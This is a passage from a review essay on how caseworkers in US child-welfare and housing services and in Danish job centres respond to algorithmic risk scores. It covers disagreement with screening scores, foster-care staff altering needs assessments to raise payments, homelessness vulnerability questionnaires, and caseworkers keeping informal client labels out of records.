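As in Allegheny, workers often guessed the score before they saw it. They expected a long history to produce a high score, which was reasonable for child-protection records. Some also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model used no criminal-justice data about parents. This mistake was easy to make because teams looked up court and child-protection records together at the start of each discussion and called both "priors".

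When a score surprised workers, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. One explanation was that the score gave too much weight to the past. One team closed a referral with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's earlier problems, including concerns about substance abuse, "are from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them. Workers also worried that a family with little history could get a low score just as the danger was growing, for example after a recent divorce or when a parent had stopped taking medication.

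Workers also suspected the model of giving too much weight to particular facts, especially alcohol use, although they were guessing at the weights. One referral alleged alcohol abuse but noted that the parents had been sober for two weeks. The team thought the score was inflated, "probably because of the alcohol". The new report could not have raised the score, although earlier referrals about drinking might have. The workers themselves gave little weight to a parent's drinking unless it endangered the child, for example if the parent drove drunk with the child in the car.

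Caseworkers objected most strongly to the score's lack of context. They knew which relatives a child was staying with under a complicated custody arrangement. In one case they argued that the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was temporarily living with a new step-parent and did not stay overnight with the biological parent. They tended to believe reports from police officers and healthcare workers more than those from young children or divorcing adults. They also knew when a family was already getting help, and gave this as part of the reason for four decisions to screen out reports. State rules allowed them to pass a new concern to a colleague with an open assessment instead of starting another one.

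But workers could also use "context" to defend a decision that had little to do with the score. In a case of suspected physical and supervisory neglect, a caseworker argued that a score of 19 was too high because the boy was not reported to be malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school. The model had used none of these details, so although they were reasons to think that the new report did not describe neglect, they could not explain why the score was high.

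Most of these criticisms are plausible, and the central one is correct, because the model did leave out the new report. But a team could make this criticism of any score it disliked, so it doesn't help the team tell whether it has noticed something important or is only defending its first impression. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so the transcripts don't show which of the disagreements were sound.

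### Two changed decisions and a worry about review

The recordings contain two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. The score was 16. One caseworker then urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously and returned to the child's lacerations, which a colleague thought could have come from scratching. The caseworker pointed out that the report did not rule out abuse, and the team reversed its decision without having learned anything new about the injury. The caseworker, already "on the fence", seems to have taken the score as a reason to reopen the discussion.

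The second case was an allegation of sexual abuse. The team had decided to screen it out because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable," and argued that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral, told them about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation. The score prompted the team to check that the new allegation would still be examined if they screened it out.

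Both changes were in favor of investigating. The article reports no case in which a team dropped a planned investigation because of a low score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may be more afraid of missing a child in danger than of investigating a family unnecessarily.

In another discussion, caseworkers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision to screen out a referral "because of the score". The concern was realistic. Staff learned in training that they could still screen out high-scoring referrals, but Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a plan for the intake manager and an administrator to review such referrals when a team wanted to screen them out. The managers also planned to look back periodically at low-scoring referrals that teams had screened in. The plan's stated purpose was supervision and training, and some review of this kind is to be expected when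 a county introduces a risk score. But a worker could reasonably conclude that screening out a high-scoring referral would attract more immediate scrutiny than screening in a low-scoring one. This fear appears much less in the transcripts than in the Allegheny interviews, but the Douglas County workers were on camera with a supervisor at the table.

A high score can reverse a decision to screen out a referral only if the team has made that decision and can see the score. The two changed decisions should therefore be compared with the number of referrals that met both conditions, not with all 207. Two reversals would be 4 percent of 50 such referrals, but 20 percent of ten. Eiermann and colleagues do not report how many of the 207 referrals had a visible score, so the transcripts can't show how often seeing a high score led a team to reverse a decision to screen out.

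### What the regression can show

Eiermann and colleagues also used logistic regression to test whether scores and decisions were associated across the referrals. The coefficient was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04 (p = 0.72). If it refers to the odds of screening in, each additional point went with about 2 percent lower odds, which is close to no relationship. The researchers treat this as confirmation that the scores did not lead workers to reconsider, except in isolated instances.

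The result is weaker than it looks, partly because the sample is small. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient is

$$-0.02 \pm 1.96 \times 0.04 \approx -0.10 \text{ to } 0.06.$$

Over the 19 steps from a score of 1 to a score of 20, the odds of screening in would about triple at the upper end of the interval and fall to less than a sixth at the lower end. In the county's old referrals, staff had screened in 46 percent of children with a score of 1 and fewer than 60 percent of those with a score of 20, so the odds were at most about 1.8 times as high at 20. The regression could easily have missed a relationship of that size.

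The regression also measures association between scores and decisions, which is slightly different from influence. Teams read a family's history before they saw the score, and the model summarised much of the same history, so scores and decisions could be related even if nobody had looked at a score. A lack of association could mean that teams ignored the tool, or that they gave more weight to the new report than to history. Families who already had a caseworker probably tended to have high scores, but a team might screen out a new referral about them because somebody was already involved. In the data, that would look like disagreement with the score.

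Comparing teams that saw the score with teams that did not would be a better test, and the county's random assignment was designed to allow this. The trial's results are in a later section, with the other checks on recorded decisions.

The recordings also come from one prosperous county, where 3.7 percent of people were poor, and cover an early version of the tool. The county has since updated the model, and teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. Workers who have seen thousands of scores may respond to them differently than workers who have just finished training.

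### Why there was so little resistance

Eiermann and colleagues looked for signs that workers opposed the tool itself, such as delaying its use or discouraging colleagues from consulting it, but found none. Workers checked the score when the protocol required it and did not treat it as a threat to their professional authority. Their complaints were about particular scores. The researchers suggest that the tool may still have been too new to provoke opposition, or that child-welfare workers, who often stay in the job only briefly, are in a weaker position to resist than judges are.

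The way the county used the tool offers a simpler explanation. Workers saw the score after they had made up their minds, and could disagree with it by sticking to their decision, so even a worker who disliked risk scores in principle had little reason to contest one. Workers were also unlikely to use a 12-minute discussion about a child to argue that the county should never have bought the software. Although the transcripts are good evidence that workers did not obstruct the tool in these meetings, they are weak evidence that workers had no objections to it in principle.

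Interviews are better at drawing out such objections. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two county agencies, and on seven observations of a screening tool in use. The researchers then discussed their initial findings in 11 focus groups with 39 people, including developers and evaluators of the tool. *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the same research.

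The published abstracts do not name the counties or the tool. The description resembles practice in Colorado, where supervisors looked up scores in team meetings and agencies took part in research trials. Allegheny County (2024) lists Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe counties in Colorado among the users of similar tools. The tool was therefore probably one used in Colorado, but we can't confirm that either agency was Douglas County, so the interviews can't be treated as a second account of the filmed meetings.

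In those two agencies, staff compared the prediction with the referral and the family's history, and the group's decision did not always match the prediction. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as additional information and as a source of accountability. It is unclear from the abstract whether accountability meant that a supervisor could use the score to defend a decision or that others could use it to question one.

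Practitioners also described serious obstacles to using the tool. Its prediction could conflict with the content of a referral or with what the law required, and they had trouble understanding and explaining it. They ran into technical problems and found the tool hard to use in a group discussion or under the conditions of a research study. Gibbs and colleagues add that people's roles in the agency affected how useful they found the tool. In the Douglas County analysis, the researchers could not follow individual workers from one meeting to the next because they told speakers apart by details such as clothing.

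## American foster-care and housing workers who enter the data behind the score

Foster-care caseworkers often fill in the form behind the score themselves, but they may have no easy way to reject the result. Workers in Allegheny and Douglas counties could disagree with a score but had little control over the data used to produce it.

The fullest account of this work comes from a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that serves about 900 families and 1,300 children under a state contract. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) covers eight months there, from August 2019 to March 2020, with 55 observed meetings and 20 interviews. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, by Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha, covers two years and 80 meetings. The interviewees in the two papers have the same jobs and years of experience,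 so the papers probably draw on the same interviews, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, the frontline workers who visit families and have about 20 cases each. Eight were supervisors. The researchers chose experienced people because most case managers leave within two years. Much of the evidence about changed answers therefore comes from supervisors and consultants describing what case managers do, although some of them said they had changed answers themselves.

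### Four tools with different consequences

| Tool | What staff enter | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) | Answers about a foster child's needs and behaviour | Recommended services, a level of foster care and a payment to the foster parents |
| Anti Sex-Trafficking Response Tool | Warning signs for foster children over ten | Compulsory referral to a specialist team if there are enough signs |
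| Legal Permanency Status | A rating of the child's current placement and the obstacles to a permanent home | A record of progress for the state |
| Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei) | A team's scores for seven areas of the child's and caregivers' lives | A discussion and a plan, but no automatic decision |

The state requires the first three. The agency developed 7ei itself.

Both papers call these tools algorithms, but 17 of the 20 interviewees did not think of CANS or 7ei that way until the interviewer prompted them. One consultant said "Yes, okay! Right!" on remembering that staff put in the scores and the computer produced the payment. Their usage is understandable, because CANS, as the papers describe it, turns answers about a child's recent behaviour into services, a type of home and a sum of money, whereas the Allegheny score estimates the chance of a future event.

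Under the trafficking tool, the team must refer a child who shows three "at-risk" signs, or a single "high-risk" or "confirmed" one. Signs include unexplained money or clothes and reluctance to talk about an older partner. Many staff found the list useful as a reminder, and a supervisor with 19 years' experience said nobody thought about trafficking when she started.

Foster-care staff disliked the compulsory referral, which took the child away from a case manager who might have spent years earning their trust. One case manager described a teenager with a long-term boyfriend. Colleagues looked at the tool and asked whether he was her pimp. Another team had to report a 12-year-old boy whose behaviour they attributed to earlier sexual trauma. The specialist team was also getting more referrals than it could handle. Staff know these children, which is a good reason to let staff explain a warning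 sign, though a worker who has grown close to a teenager may also miss what a checklist would catch. Saxena and colleagues report many complaints about this tool but no cases of staff changing their answers.

Teams were mostly indifferent to the Legal Permanency Status rating. In 35 of the 40 meetings where the researchers saw it used, the team left it until near the end. A placement could become "Good" because a court had set a hearing date, even though the child might wait another three years for a permanent home. Teams had little reason to manipulate the rating because it changed nothing for the family, and one supervisor let the consultants score it however they liked.

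### From a questionnaire to a payment

CANS was different because money depended on it. Its designers meant it to give everyone involved with a child a shared description of the child's needs. The assessment has 104 items in eight areas. A caseworker completes it within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and again every six months.

The caseworker typically scores the items on paper while talking to the foster parents, then enters the answers into the computer at the agency. The software recommends mental-health services and a level of foster care from 1 to 5, where the higher levels require foster parents with more training. It then calculates how much the state will pay the foster parents.

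The state's Department of Children and Families had decided to tie foster parents' payments to the needs assessment, CANS, so that a child with greater needs brought a higher payment. Of the 20 interviewees, 17 readily identified CANS as the "rate-setting tool". The link makes sense because, as one supervisor pointed out, foster parents of high-needs children spend more time managing behaviour and driving to therapy. Policymakers also hoped that better care would reduce children's needs and therefore the cost.

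But a foster parent who helped a child recover could expect a lower payment at the next six-month assessment. Another supervisor complained that some of the most committed foster parents got half as much as others who put in no effort. A reduction would be fair if the work had become easier, but if the child was calmer because someone was still driving them to therapy and activities every week, the state was paying less for the work that kept the child well.

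### Changing the answers

When foster parents objected to the payment rate, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the software produced a higher payment. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees recognised this practice. Staff thought the base payment was too low, and good foster homes were scarce. If foster parents gave up, the child would have to move again, and repeated moves make it harder for children to form lasting relationships. A supervisor with 30 years' experience had known foster parents who ended placements because they could no longer support the child.

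Some requests did not come from hardship. Another supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child, regarded that as their standard rate and demanded it for the next. The researchers also heard about people who took in several children and ran foster care like a business. If a caseworker refused any of these foster parents, the child might lose a home.

Staff changed some scores to account for needs that the form could not record, because CANS covers only the previous 30 days. One child had a severe depressive episode around the holidays every year and needed round-the-clock care, so a foster parent had to leave their job. Staff expected these episodes, but an assessment earlier in the year would not show them. "So we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs," a consultant said. The edited scores arguably described the child's needs better than strictly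 accurate ones would have.

Staff also changed scores because there was nowhere to put a child, which is harder to defend. The software might recommend a residential centre when the centres had hardly any places. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that staff then altered the scores to fit a group home or foster home that was not equipped for the child. This presumably meant making the child's needs look smaller, whereas getting a higher payment meant making them look greater. The papers don't explain what staff did when they needed both the placement and the higher payment.

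For payments, caseworkers had an official alternative to changing the answers. With a supervisor's approval, they could request an "exceptional rate" to cover things such as transport or school activities. The supervisor who described this option to the researchers said people rarely thought of it until they were submitting an assessment due the next day. Like an override in Allegheny, the request took extra work, and changing an answer was quicker.

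Staff disagreed about whether any of this was wrong. One supervisor said caseworkers were under pressure to inflate scores and that "children are being exploited for payment." Eight interviewees saw nothing unethical or unsound in the decisions, because this was how the system worked. The program director thought frontline agencies exist to make contradictory policies workable. In the director's view, CANS was "basically policy", so staff bent it where necessary, and calling that gaming the algorithm would mean they were gaming all policy. Saxena and Guha prefer to call much of it repair work, meaning the extra labour of getting a disrupted process working again.

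The answers that determined a foster child's payment rate could also trigger therapy, so a caseworker who exaggerated a child's distress to secure an adequate rate might send the child to therapy they did not need. One case manager imagined a therapist asking why the child was so sad and the child replying, "I'm not sad." Unneeded therapy cost the agency money and gave children who had already been through a lot the message that something was wrong with them. The exceptional rate would have avoided this, because it changed the payment without changing the description of the child.

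Manipulated scores also made it difficult to learn from the data. The agency's data specialists described cases in which payments kept rising, and they attributed the increases to manipulation. But payments could also rise because a child was getting worse, and the inflated records would not help anyone tell which had happened. The researchers did not compare the altered assessments with independent ones, so the size of the changes is unknown.

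Caseworkers may also have reason to understate needs in the data they enter. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a 2004 study in which clinical therapists were more likely than caseworkers to find mental-health needs. The therapists were trained to spot these needs and were paid for treating them, while caseworkers had to make more calls and appointments for each new need. A caseworker might therefore overlook a need when it only creates work, but exaggerate it when doing so keeps a foster home open.

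### Little time, uncertain answers and new staff

A proper CANS assessment could take hours, because the caseworker was supposed to interview teachers and other people who knew the child. Because their caseloads were high, caseworkers usually spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the answers. Two data specialists said that caseworkers' yearly performance reviews took into account whether they submitted CANS on time. Caseworkers therefore risked a worse review if they took another week to check the foster parents' account.

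Scores could mislead even when workers answered carefully. The agency's clinical therapist explained that children's behaviour sometimes gets worse when they start therapy, because they have begun to deal with what happened to them. In CANS this looks like deterioration. The therapist was happy with the form as a structured way to talk about a child, but objected when people made decisions because two sets of scores showed no improvement. The caseworkers were unaware of this concern and were more troubled that the form recorded behaviour without the trauma or relationships behind it.

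Turnover made these problems harder to manage. According to research cited by Saxena and Guha, caseworkers need about two years to learn the job, and most leave before then. The agency trained and certified everyone to complete CANS, but not to deal with a foster parent who wanted a higher rate. Ten interviewees said that newcomers learned this from colleagues, including how to change the CANS answers. Saxena and Guha add that newcomers learned to do so without raising red flags.

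The program director worried instead that new graduates were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day." Both accounts could be true, since a tired newcomer might accept a list of recommended services without question and still change the scores when a foster parent threatened to quit. The researchers also argue in the 2023 paper that risk assessments have worsened turnover by making casework more adversarial, but they rely on earlier literature for this and did not measure why people left this agency.

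### The tool that workers liked

Staff were much more positive about 7ei. It follows trauma-informed care, an approach in which workers try to understand how frightening or harmful experiences affect a person's behaviour. A team discusses and scores seven areas, including the child's exposure to trauma, ability to regulate emotions and relationships, as well as the caregivers' capacity to cope. The team then agrees on what to do next.

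The discussion could lead to ordinary steps. A consultant said that not everyone needed therapy, and sometimes a family benefited from a picnic or a sport they had never tried together. Teams could spend more time on the areas that mattered in each case. One case manager liked not having to make decisions alone, and said the tool guided her thinking but did not determine what she did.

The agency's leaders had refused to combine the seven areas into a single number because they expected staff to manipulate an assessment tied to one measure. Their experience with CANS suggests they were right to be careful. They did use the scores to follow cases. For example, a decline in a child's emotional regulation prompted a consultation with a clinical supervisor.

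It is hard to know how much of the enthusiasm was for the tool itself. The agency supported 7ei with training, specialist advice and long meetings in which experienced colleagues helped new ones, and people might have liked those meetings whatever form they used. Eleven interviewees complained that 7ei added to their workload. It also could not help when a court or the district attorney's office opposed returning a child to parents who had done everything the team had asked.

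Staff often mentioned an independent study that had found better results for children, but only the program director could locate it for the researchers. The staff's confidence seems to have come mainly from seeing the tool used and hearing colleagues praise it. The program may still have worked, but its popularity among staff is weak evidence that it did.

### What the notes contain and the scores omit

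Caseworkers also write notes, in which they can explain what a score leaves out. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares such notes with scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form that investigators in Washington State filled in for each family. The data came from an earlier project, published in 2002, whose researchers read the notes for 2,000 cases and coded the risks described in them.

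In the comparison, the form recorded "no risk" in 32 percent of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 27 percent of those where they described economic hardship, and 23 percent of those where they described a family without basic resources. The figure was only 4 percent where the notes described medical evidence of neglect. Anyone who used the scores alone would have missed many families' problems with money and housing.

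The form also sometimes showed more risk than the notes did. In 45 percent of cases where the notes described no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the form listed that risk as moderate or higher.

The same caseworker normally wrote the notes and chose the scores, so these figures don't measure mistakes on the form. The notes and scores could differ for a good reason. For example, a caseworker might score confirmed sexual abuse as high risk but write that the child was now safe because a parent had acted to protect them. A model built from the scores would leave out that explanation.

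The form also recorded caseworkers' opinions as numbers, which made them look like facts. One item rated parents' "cooperation with agency". In a statistical model of overall risk, each step towards worse cooperation was associated with about 52 percent higher odds of a higher-risk classification. The overall rating appears to have come from the same assessment, so the result shows that caseworkers who found parents uncooperative also tended to consider the family riskier, not that uncooperative parents are more likely to harm their children. The caseworkers may have been right in many cases, but parents can be uncooperative because a caseworker treated them badly, which the form had no item to record.

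Casenotes also reflect the caseworker's point of view. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) analysed notes from an agency in the same Midwestern child-welfare system as the CANS research. They found risks that scores rarely capture, including close surveillance of parents and parents' lack of say in decisions, and risks that rose and fell over the life of a case. But they warn against using notes to predict maltreatment, because the notes have their own biases and gaps.

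### Asking homeless people to prove their vulnerability

Workers in homelessness services have used questionnaires to decide who gets scarce housing. Federal rules began to encourage this in 2008, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), and housing providers that want federal funding must use a tool that scores applicants' vulnerability. The most common was the Vulnerability Index and Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). A worker reads the questions aloud and adds up the points to get a score from 0 to 17.

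*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) reproduces a question about where a person sleeps. The answers "shelter", "transitional housing" and "safe haven" score zero points, and any other answer scores one. Read literally, that rule also gives a point to someone who refuses to answer.

Other questions were much more intrusive. A single question asked about exchanging sex for money, running drugs and having unprotected sex with a stranger. To answer yes, an applicant had to disclose something humiliating and possibly criminal to a worker they might have just met, but answering no could lose them a point towards a home. A worker who suspected a false denial had to choose between recording the answer and recording what they believed.

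In Los Angeles, scores once determined applicants' order in the queue, so one extra point could move a person from 9 to 10 and ahead of everyone with a 9. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study with policymakers there, explains that the housing authority now uses a revised questionnaire and uses the score to decide who is eligible rather than to rank people. Under the new policy, an extra point should matter mainly to applicants near the cut-off.

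The VI-SPDAT was not very good at finding the people in most danger, either. In a 2018 analysis, Allegheny County found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. The county has since replaced the questionnaire, and by December 2020 its maintainers had announced that they would phase it out.

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied an unnamed US county that had also stopped relying on a questionnaire. The county worried that applicants gave inaccurate answers and that the questions could retraumatise them. Under its new system, a worker asks a few questions about eligibility and presses a button, and the software calculates the score from government records.

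The software estimates how likely three things are if the person stays homeless for another year: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and at least one stay in jail. It combines these into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the person's place on the housing waiting lists. Someone who is very ill but avoids hospitals could score low, because the model predicts service use as well as harm.

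Workers can't change a score they think is too low, but they can run an alternative assessment based on the old questionnaire, and the county then uses that score for the waiting lists. They also use this assessment for people with less than 90 days of county records. If they think both scores are wrong, they can file a request for priority, which happens rarely. Workers can therefore contest a score officially instead of quietly editing it, as caseworkers did with CANS. But the alternative assessment brings back the self-reported answers the county had wanted to avoid, and workers can again influence the result through how they ask questions or record answers.

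When a caseworker in Wisconsin exaggerated a child's needs, the state paid more. In the housing county, however, vacancies could serve fewer than half of the people who were homeless, so moving one person up the list probably meant that someone else waited longer. A worker meets the applicant and knows why the score seems unfair, but usually knows much less about the person who would lose the place.

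Kuo and colleagues interviewed county workers, outside service providers and people who were or had been homeless. They showed each person comic strips with a panel left empty, asked how that part of the system should work, and then showed them how it actually worked. This let people without technical training criticise particular choices. Participants raised concerns about the system's aim, its data, the model's design and how the county used it. The method draws out such objections better than it shows what a worker does when an applicant gets a score of 3.

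There is less research on housing workers than on child protection. Kuo and colleagues mention one closely related earlier study, in which Karusala and colleagues interviewed policymakers and homeless-service providers about how they handled data from a questionnaire and what else they wanted to use it for.

### Language models and case notes

More recently, researchers have tried to use caseworkers' notes instead of adding another form. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites design sessions in which homelessness caseworkers were interested in tools, including language models, that would help them find and use information in long case files. This is a more modest request than prediction, and it would help when turnover leaves a new caseworker to learn a family's history from what others wrote.

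Moon and colleagues worked with a child-welfare agency in Canada, so their results cover similar records but not the American workers described here. The agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. The researchers used a language model to identify case notes that dealt with the goals in a family's service plan, then checked its answers against their own labels. They ran the model locally because the notes were sensitive.

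They concluded that such tools could help workers notice progress or gaps in a case. The models failed on developments that took social-work training and judgement to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with.

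## Job consultants and the prediction of long-term unemployment in Denmark

Foster-care workers in Wisconsin changed the answers used to calculate a score, while caseworkers in Danish job centres, often called job consultants, have kept some of their judgements out of the files, which limits what a model can learn.

Danish municipalities run 94 job centres. When a person applies for cash benefits, a caseworker must decide whether they could take a full-time job within three months. If so, they go into match group 2.2, "ready to work". If illness or another problem rules that out for now, they go into 2.3, "ready for activation measures", which can include courses that assess or build up their ability to work. The law has since renumbered these groups 6.2 and 6.3. It also has other groups for people such as claimants under 30.

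The match group determines what the job centre can demand. People in 2.2 must look for work, which in practice means at least two applications a week. If they don't, caseworkers must sanction them by temporarily stopping their payments. It is much harder to sanction people in 2.3 or push them into an activity.

The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment introduced the national profiling tool to estimate how long a person will stay on benefits, based on a comparison with people from similar backgrounds. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*, the tool's inputs include gender, age, residence, education, income, ethnicity and history of illness. The caseworker may see the words "increased risk of long-term unemployment" on the screen.

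A healthy 58-year-old whose trade has disappeared from the area could have a high risk of long-term unemployment and still be ready to work. Someone recovering from an operation may be unable to work this month but have good prospects. The prediction might help a caseworker decide how much support each of them needs, but it doesn't show whether they can take a job, which is the legal question.

In their Aalborg University master's thesis, *A case study of the practical use of a case management system*, Hertz and Zoorob (2022) note that the agency's tool has caused a lot of public debate since its introduction in 2015. The agency rolled it out despite criticism from several experts in data law. During the thesis fieldwork, it was still much discussed among caseworkers and at a software company with a similar product.

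Most research on Danish job consultants concerns tools that were experimental, imagined or delayed, so it is better evidence of how the consultants work and what help they would like than of how they respond to a score.

### Categories that stayed out of the files

In *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) studied a large job centre in the Copenhagen region that wanted to use AI to predict long-term unemployment. Computer scientists in the same research project had begun experimenting with anonymised cases, but the records did not explain why caseworkers put people in a match group or moved them to another. The most common recorded reason for leaving a group was "other" or "change to other match group". These entries were of little use to developers, who needed to know, among other things, whether a case had ended with a job.

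To find out what was missing, the researchers spent a total of four weeks at the job centre between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. They observed and interviewed seven caseworkers, typically following one through a whole working day and returning the next day for an interview of an hour or more. Only two of the seven were trained social workers. The others included a former sales manager and a substance-abuse counsellor. Two of the seven had been welfare clients themselves.

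The caseworkers found the two official groups too crude. One caseworker had a client in 2.2 who had not worked for eight years. The caseworker took this as a sign that something was wrong, but moving him to 2.3 required medical evidence, which the file did not contain. "You have to be almost dead before you can become a 2.3," one caseworker said. Doctors' records could be slow to arrive, and some clients refused an examination or missed the appointment. Managers also restricted transfers to 2.3, at a time when the government wanted to move 20,700 people from 2.3 to 2.2.

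So the staff developed their own vocabulary, which included these categories:

| What caseworkers called people | Whom they meant |
|---|---|
| "Light" or "good" 2.2s | People able to work, whether they wanted a job or seemed lazy |
| "Heavy" or "bad" 2.2s | People who did not really fit the group, such as those who had been there a long time or smelled of alcohol |
| "Coming" 2.3s | People waiting for the documents they needed to move to 2.3 |
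| "Best" 2.3s | People who were willing to work or close to moving to 2.2 |
| "Heavy" or "permanent" 2.3s | People with a mental illness, an addiction or a violent background, and people who complained |

Caseworkers acted on these labels. One who ran a course in job skills invited only "the best 2.3's". Teams used the labels to pass cases to colleagues who were good with a particular problem, such as addiction, and to prepare for clients who might be violent. Another caseworker let a "heavy" 2.2 client, whom the researchers call Lene, apply for two jobs over two weeks instead of the required four. The caseworker knew the law did not allow this, but thought Lene would break down if the job centre sanctioned her.

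The caseworkers did not write the labels down. Clients have a right to read their files, and staff thought it would hurt someone to find that the job centre considered them "heavy". They also worried that a label would outlast the behaviour behind it. One caseworker took over a client whom a colleague had described as aggressive and found that he was not. Caseworkers can easily drop a description they heard from a colleague, but a written one could follow the client for years. The plan to introduce AI made staff more reluctant to record the labels, and they were quite content for the software to lack this information, because it could spread the labels to people who did not know what the caseworkers had meant by them.

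Petersen and colleagues present this as a moral choice, and it is easy to sympathise with it. But the right of access exists so that people can find out what officials think of them and object. A man whom the staff consider lazy can't dispute a label he never sees, and a woman who misses out on a course won't learn that the staff didn't count her among the best 2.3s. Keeping the labels off the record protects clients from a lasting stigma, but it also spares caseworkers from justifying their judgements. The researchers aimed to describe the caseworkers' reasons, not to judge them, so the study doesn't show which effect matters more.

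### What a model would learn instead

An invented job centre shows what these gaps do to a model. It has 100 people in group 2.2. The caseworkers privately consider 60 of them "light" and 40 "heavy", and within a year 80 percent of the light clients and 20 percent of the heavy ones find a job. A model that knows only the official group will give everyone the same chance of finding work:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

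This is much too low for the light clients and much too high for the heavy ones.

More data would help to some extent. If the files show how long people have been out of work, the model can identify many of the heavy clients. It will then learn that people with long gaps in employment seldom find jobs, but not why a caseworker thinks a particular client could not cope with a job.

The files can also be misleading. When a "coming" 2.3 gets the doctor's letter and changes group, their health may be the same as it was months earlier. If Lene's caseworker did not record the lighter requirement, a model's data would show only that she had avoided sanctions, and the model might group her with people who had sent every application.

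Attendance at the job skills course could be a good predictor of employment even if the course did not help anyone find work, because the caseworker invited the people who seemed closest to a job. Suppose half the people who attend find work, compared with a fifth of the other 2.3s. A manager who sent everyone on the course because of this result would probably see less improvement than they expected.

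A model can forecast whether people will find work without reproducing anyone's reasoning, provided that the records show who found work and contain enough facts that correlate with finding it. Petersen and colleagues' argument that AI can predict accurately only if it has all the criteria, formal and informal, that people use in their decisions is therefore too strong for long-term unemployment. Their argument is stronger against a tool that recommends a match group, because its developers would have to train it on the official decisions, many of which the caseworkers themselves thought were wrong.

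### Voting on an imagined tool

Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, asked caseworkers what they would want from AI. They held a workshop in October 2019 with the Danish Association of Social Workers. Between 35 and 40 caseworkers came, but only nine or ten of them had worked in a job centre. The participants discussed a fictional 40-year-old client with arthritis and early signs of depression, and then voted on what an algorithm should do in four decisions:

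| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Whether to begin with a "soft start" on an internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Whether to move the client to a less demanding internship | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Many participants saw the request for medical records as a routine step, which may be why nine of them were willing to automate it. It looked less routine in the researchers' interviews with four job-centre caseworkers and a manager, their telephone conversations with more caseworkers, and their observations of six client meetings. One caseworker had recently held a first meeting in a psychiatric hospital with a client who was about to leave. With some mental-health problems, doctors may still be working on a diagnosis. Clients can also take a request for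 their records as a sign of distrust, so a caseworker may wait until they know each other better.

Flügge and colleagues treat the votes with caution and conclude that caseworkers, too, risk oversimplifying their decisions when they discuss them in the abstract. The same caution should apply to the participants' fears, since people who have never used a tool can misjudge its harms as easily as its benefits.

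Caseworkers mainly wanted an algorithm to help them persuade managers and clients. Managers have to approve the cost of medical documentation, and an algorithm's advice might help to convince them. It might also help with a hesitant client. One participant imagined being able to say that most people in the client's situation had benefited from a particular step. But if managers give weight to the tool's advice, they will also do so when it contradicts the caseworker, as call screeners in Allegheny County had already found.

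One participant compared the ideal tool to Clippy, the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. It could show that a client had failed to complete any of their last nine internships, the participant said, "but it should not be archived, I am still the caseworker". Petersen and colleagues found a similar practice, in which caseworkers used a judgement without recording it. Others worried about losing their skills, as people who rely on GPS can lose the ability to find their way around Copenhagen. One person feared that caseworkers would consult the software instead of each other.

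### A file with many authors

That last worry relates to Flügge and colleagues' main argument that casework is joint work, even though the system records each decision as an individual's. Before meeting a client, a caseworker reads notes by earlier caseworkers, statements from doctors and sometimes papers from a union or another municipal department. Earlier research found this information scattered across more than 20 IT systems and organisations. A caseworker's decision therefore depends on what many other people wrote and whether the caseworker understands what they meant.

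One of the caseworkers interviewed had a client who had used cannabis heavily for several years. Neither the drug use nor treatment for it excused her from the duties of a job-ready client. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting anyway, so that she could concentrate on starting treatment, and suggested that they meet with her rehabilitation counsellor to agree on a plan. A colleague who took over the case could ask what the sick-leave entry meant, but a model would have to treat it as literally true.

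The researchers also saw caseworkers leave notes to warn colleagues that a client had depression or easily became aggressive. In the other study, aggression was one of the traits that staff had kept out of the files. Offices may have different habits, or caseworkers may find it more acceptable to write down a safety warning than a remark about someone being "heavy". The difference matters for a model trained on files from several municipalities, because the absence of a warning might be a good sign about a client in one office and mean nothing in another.

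### When the usual requirements lapsed

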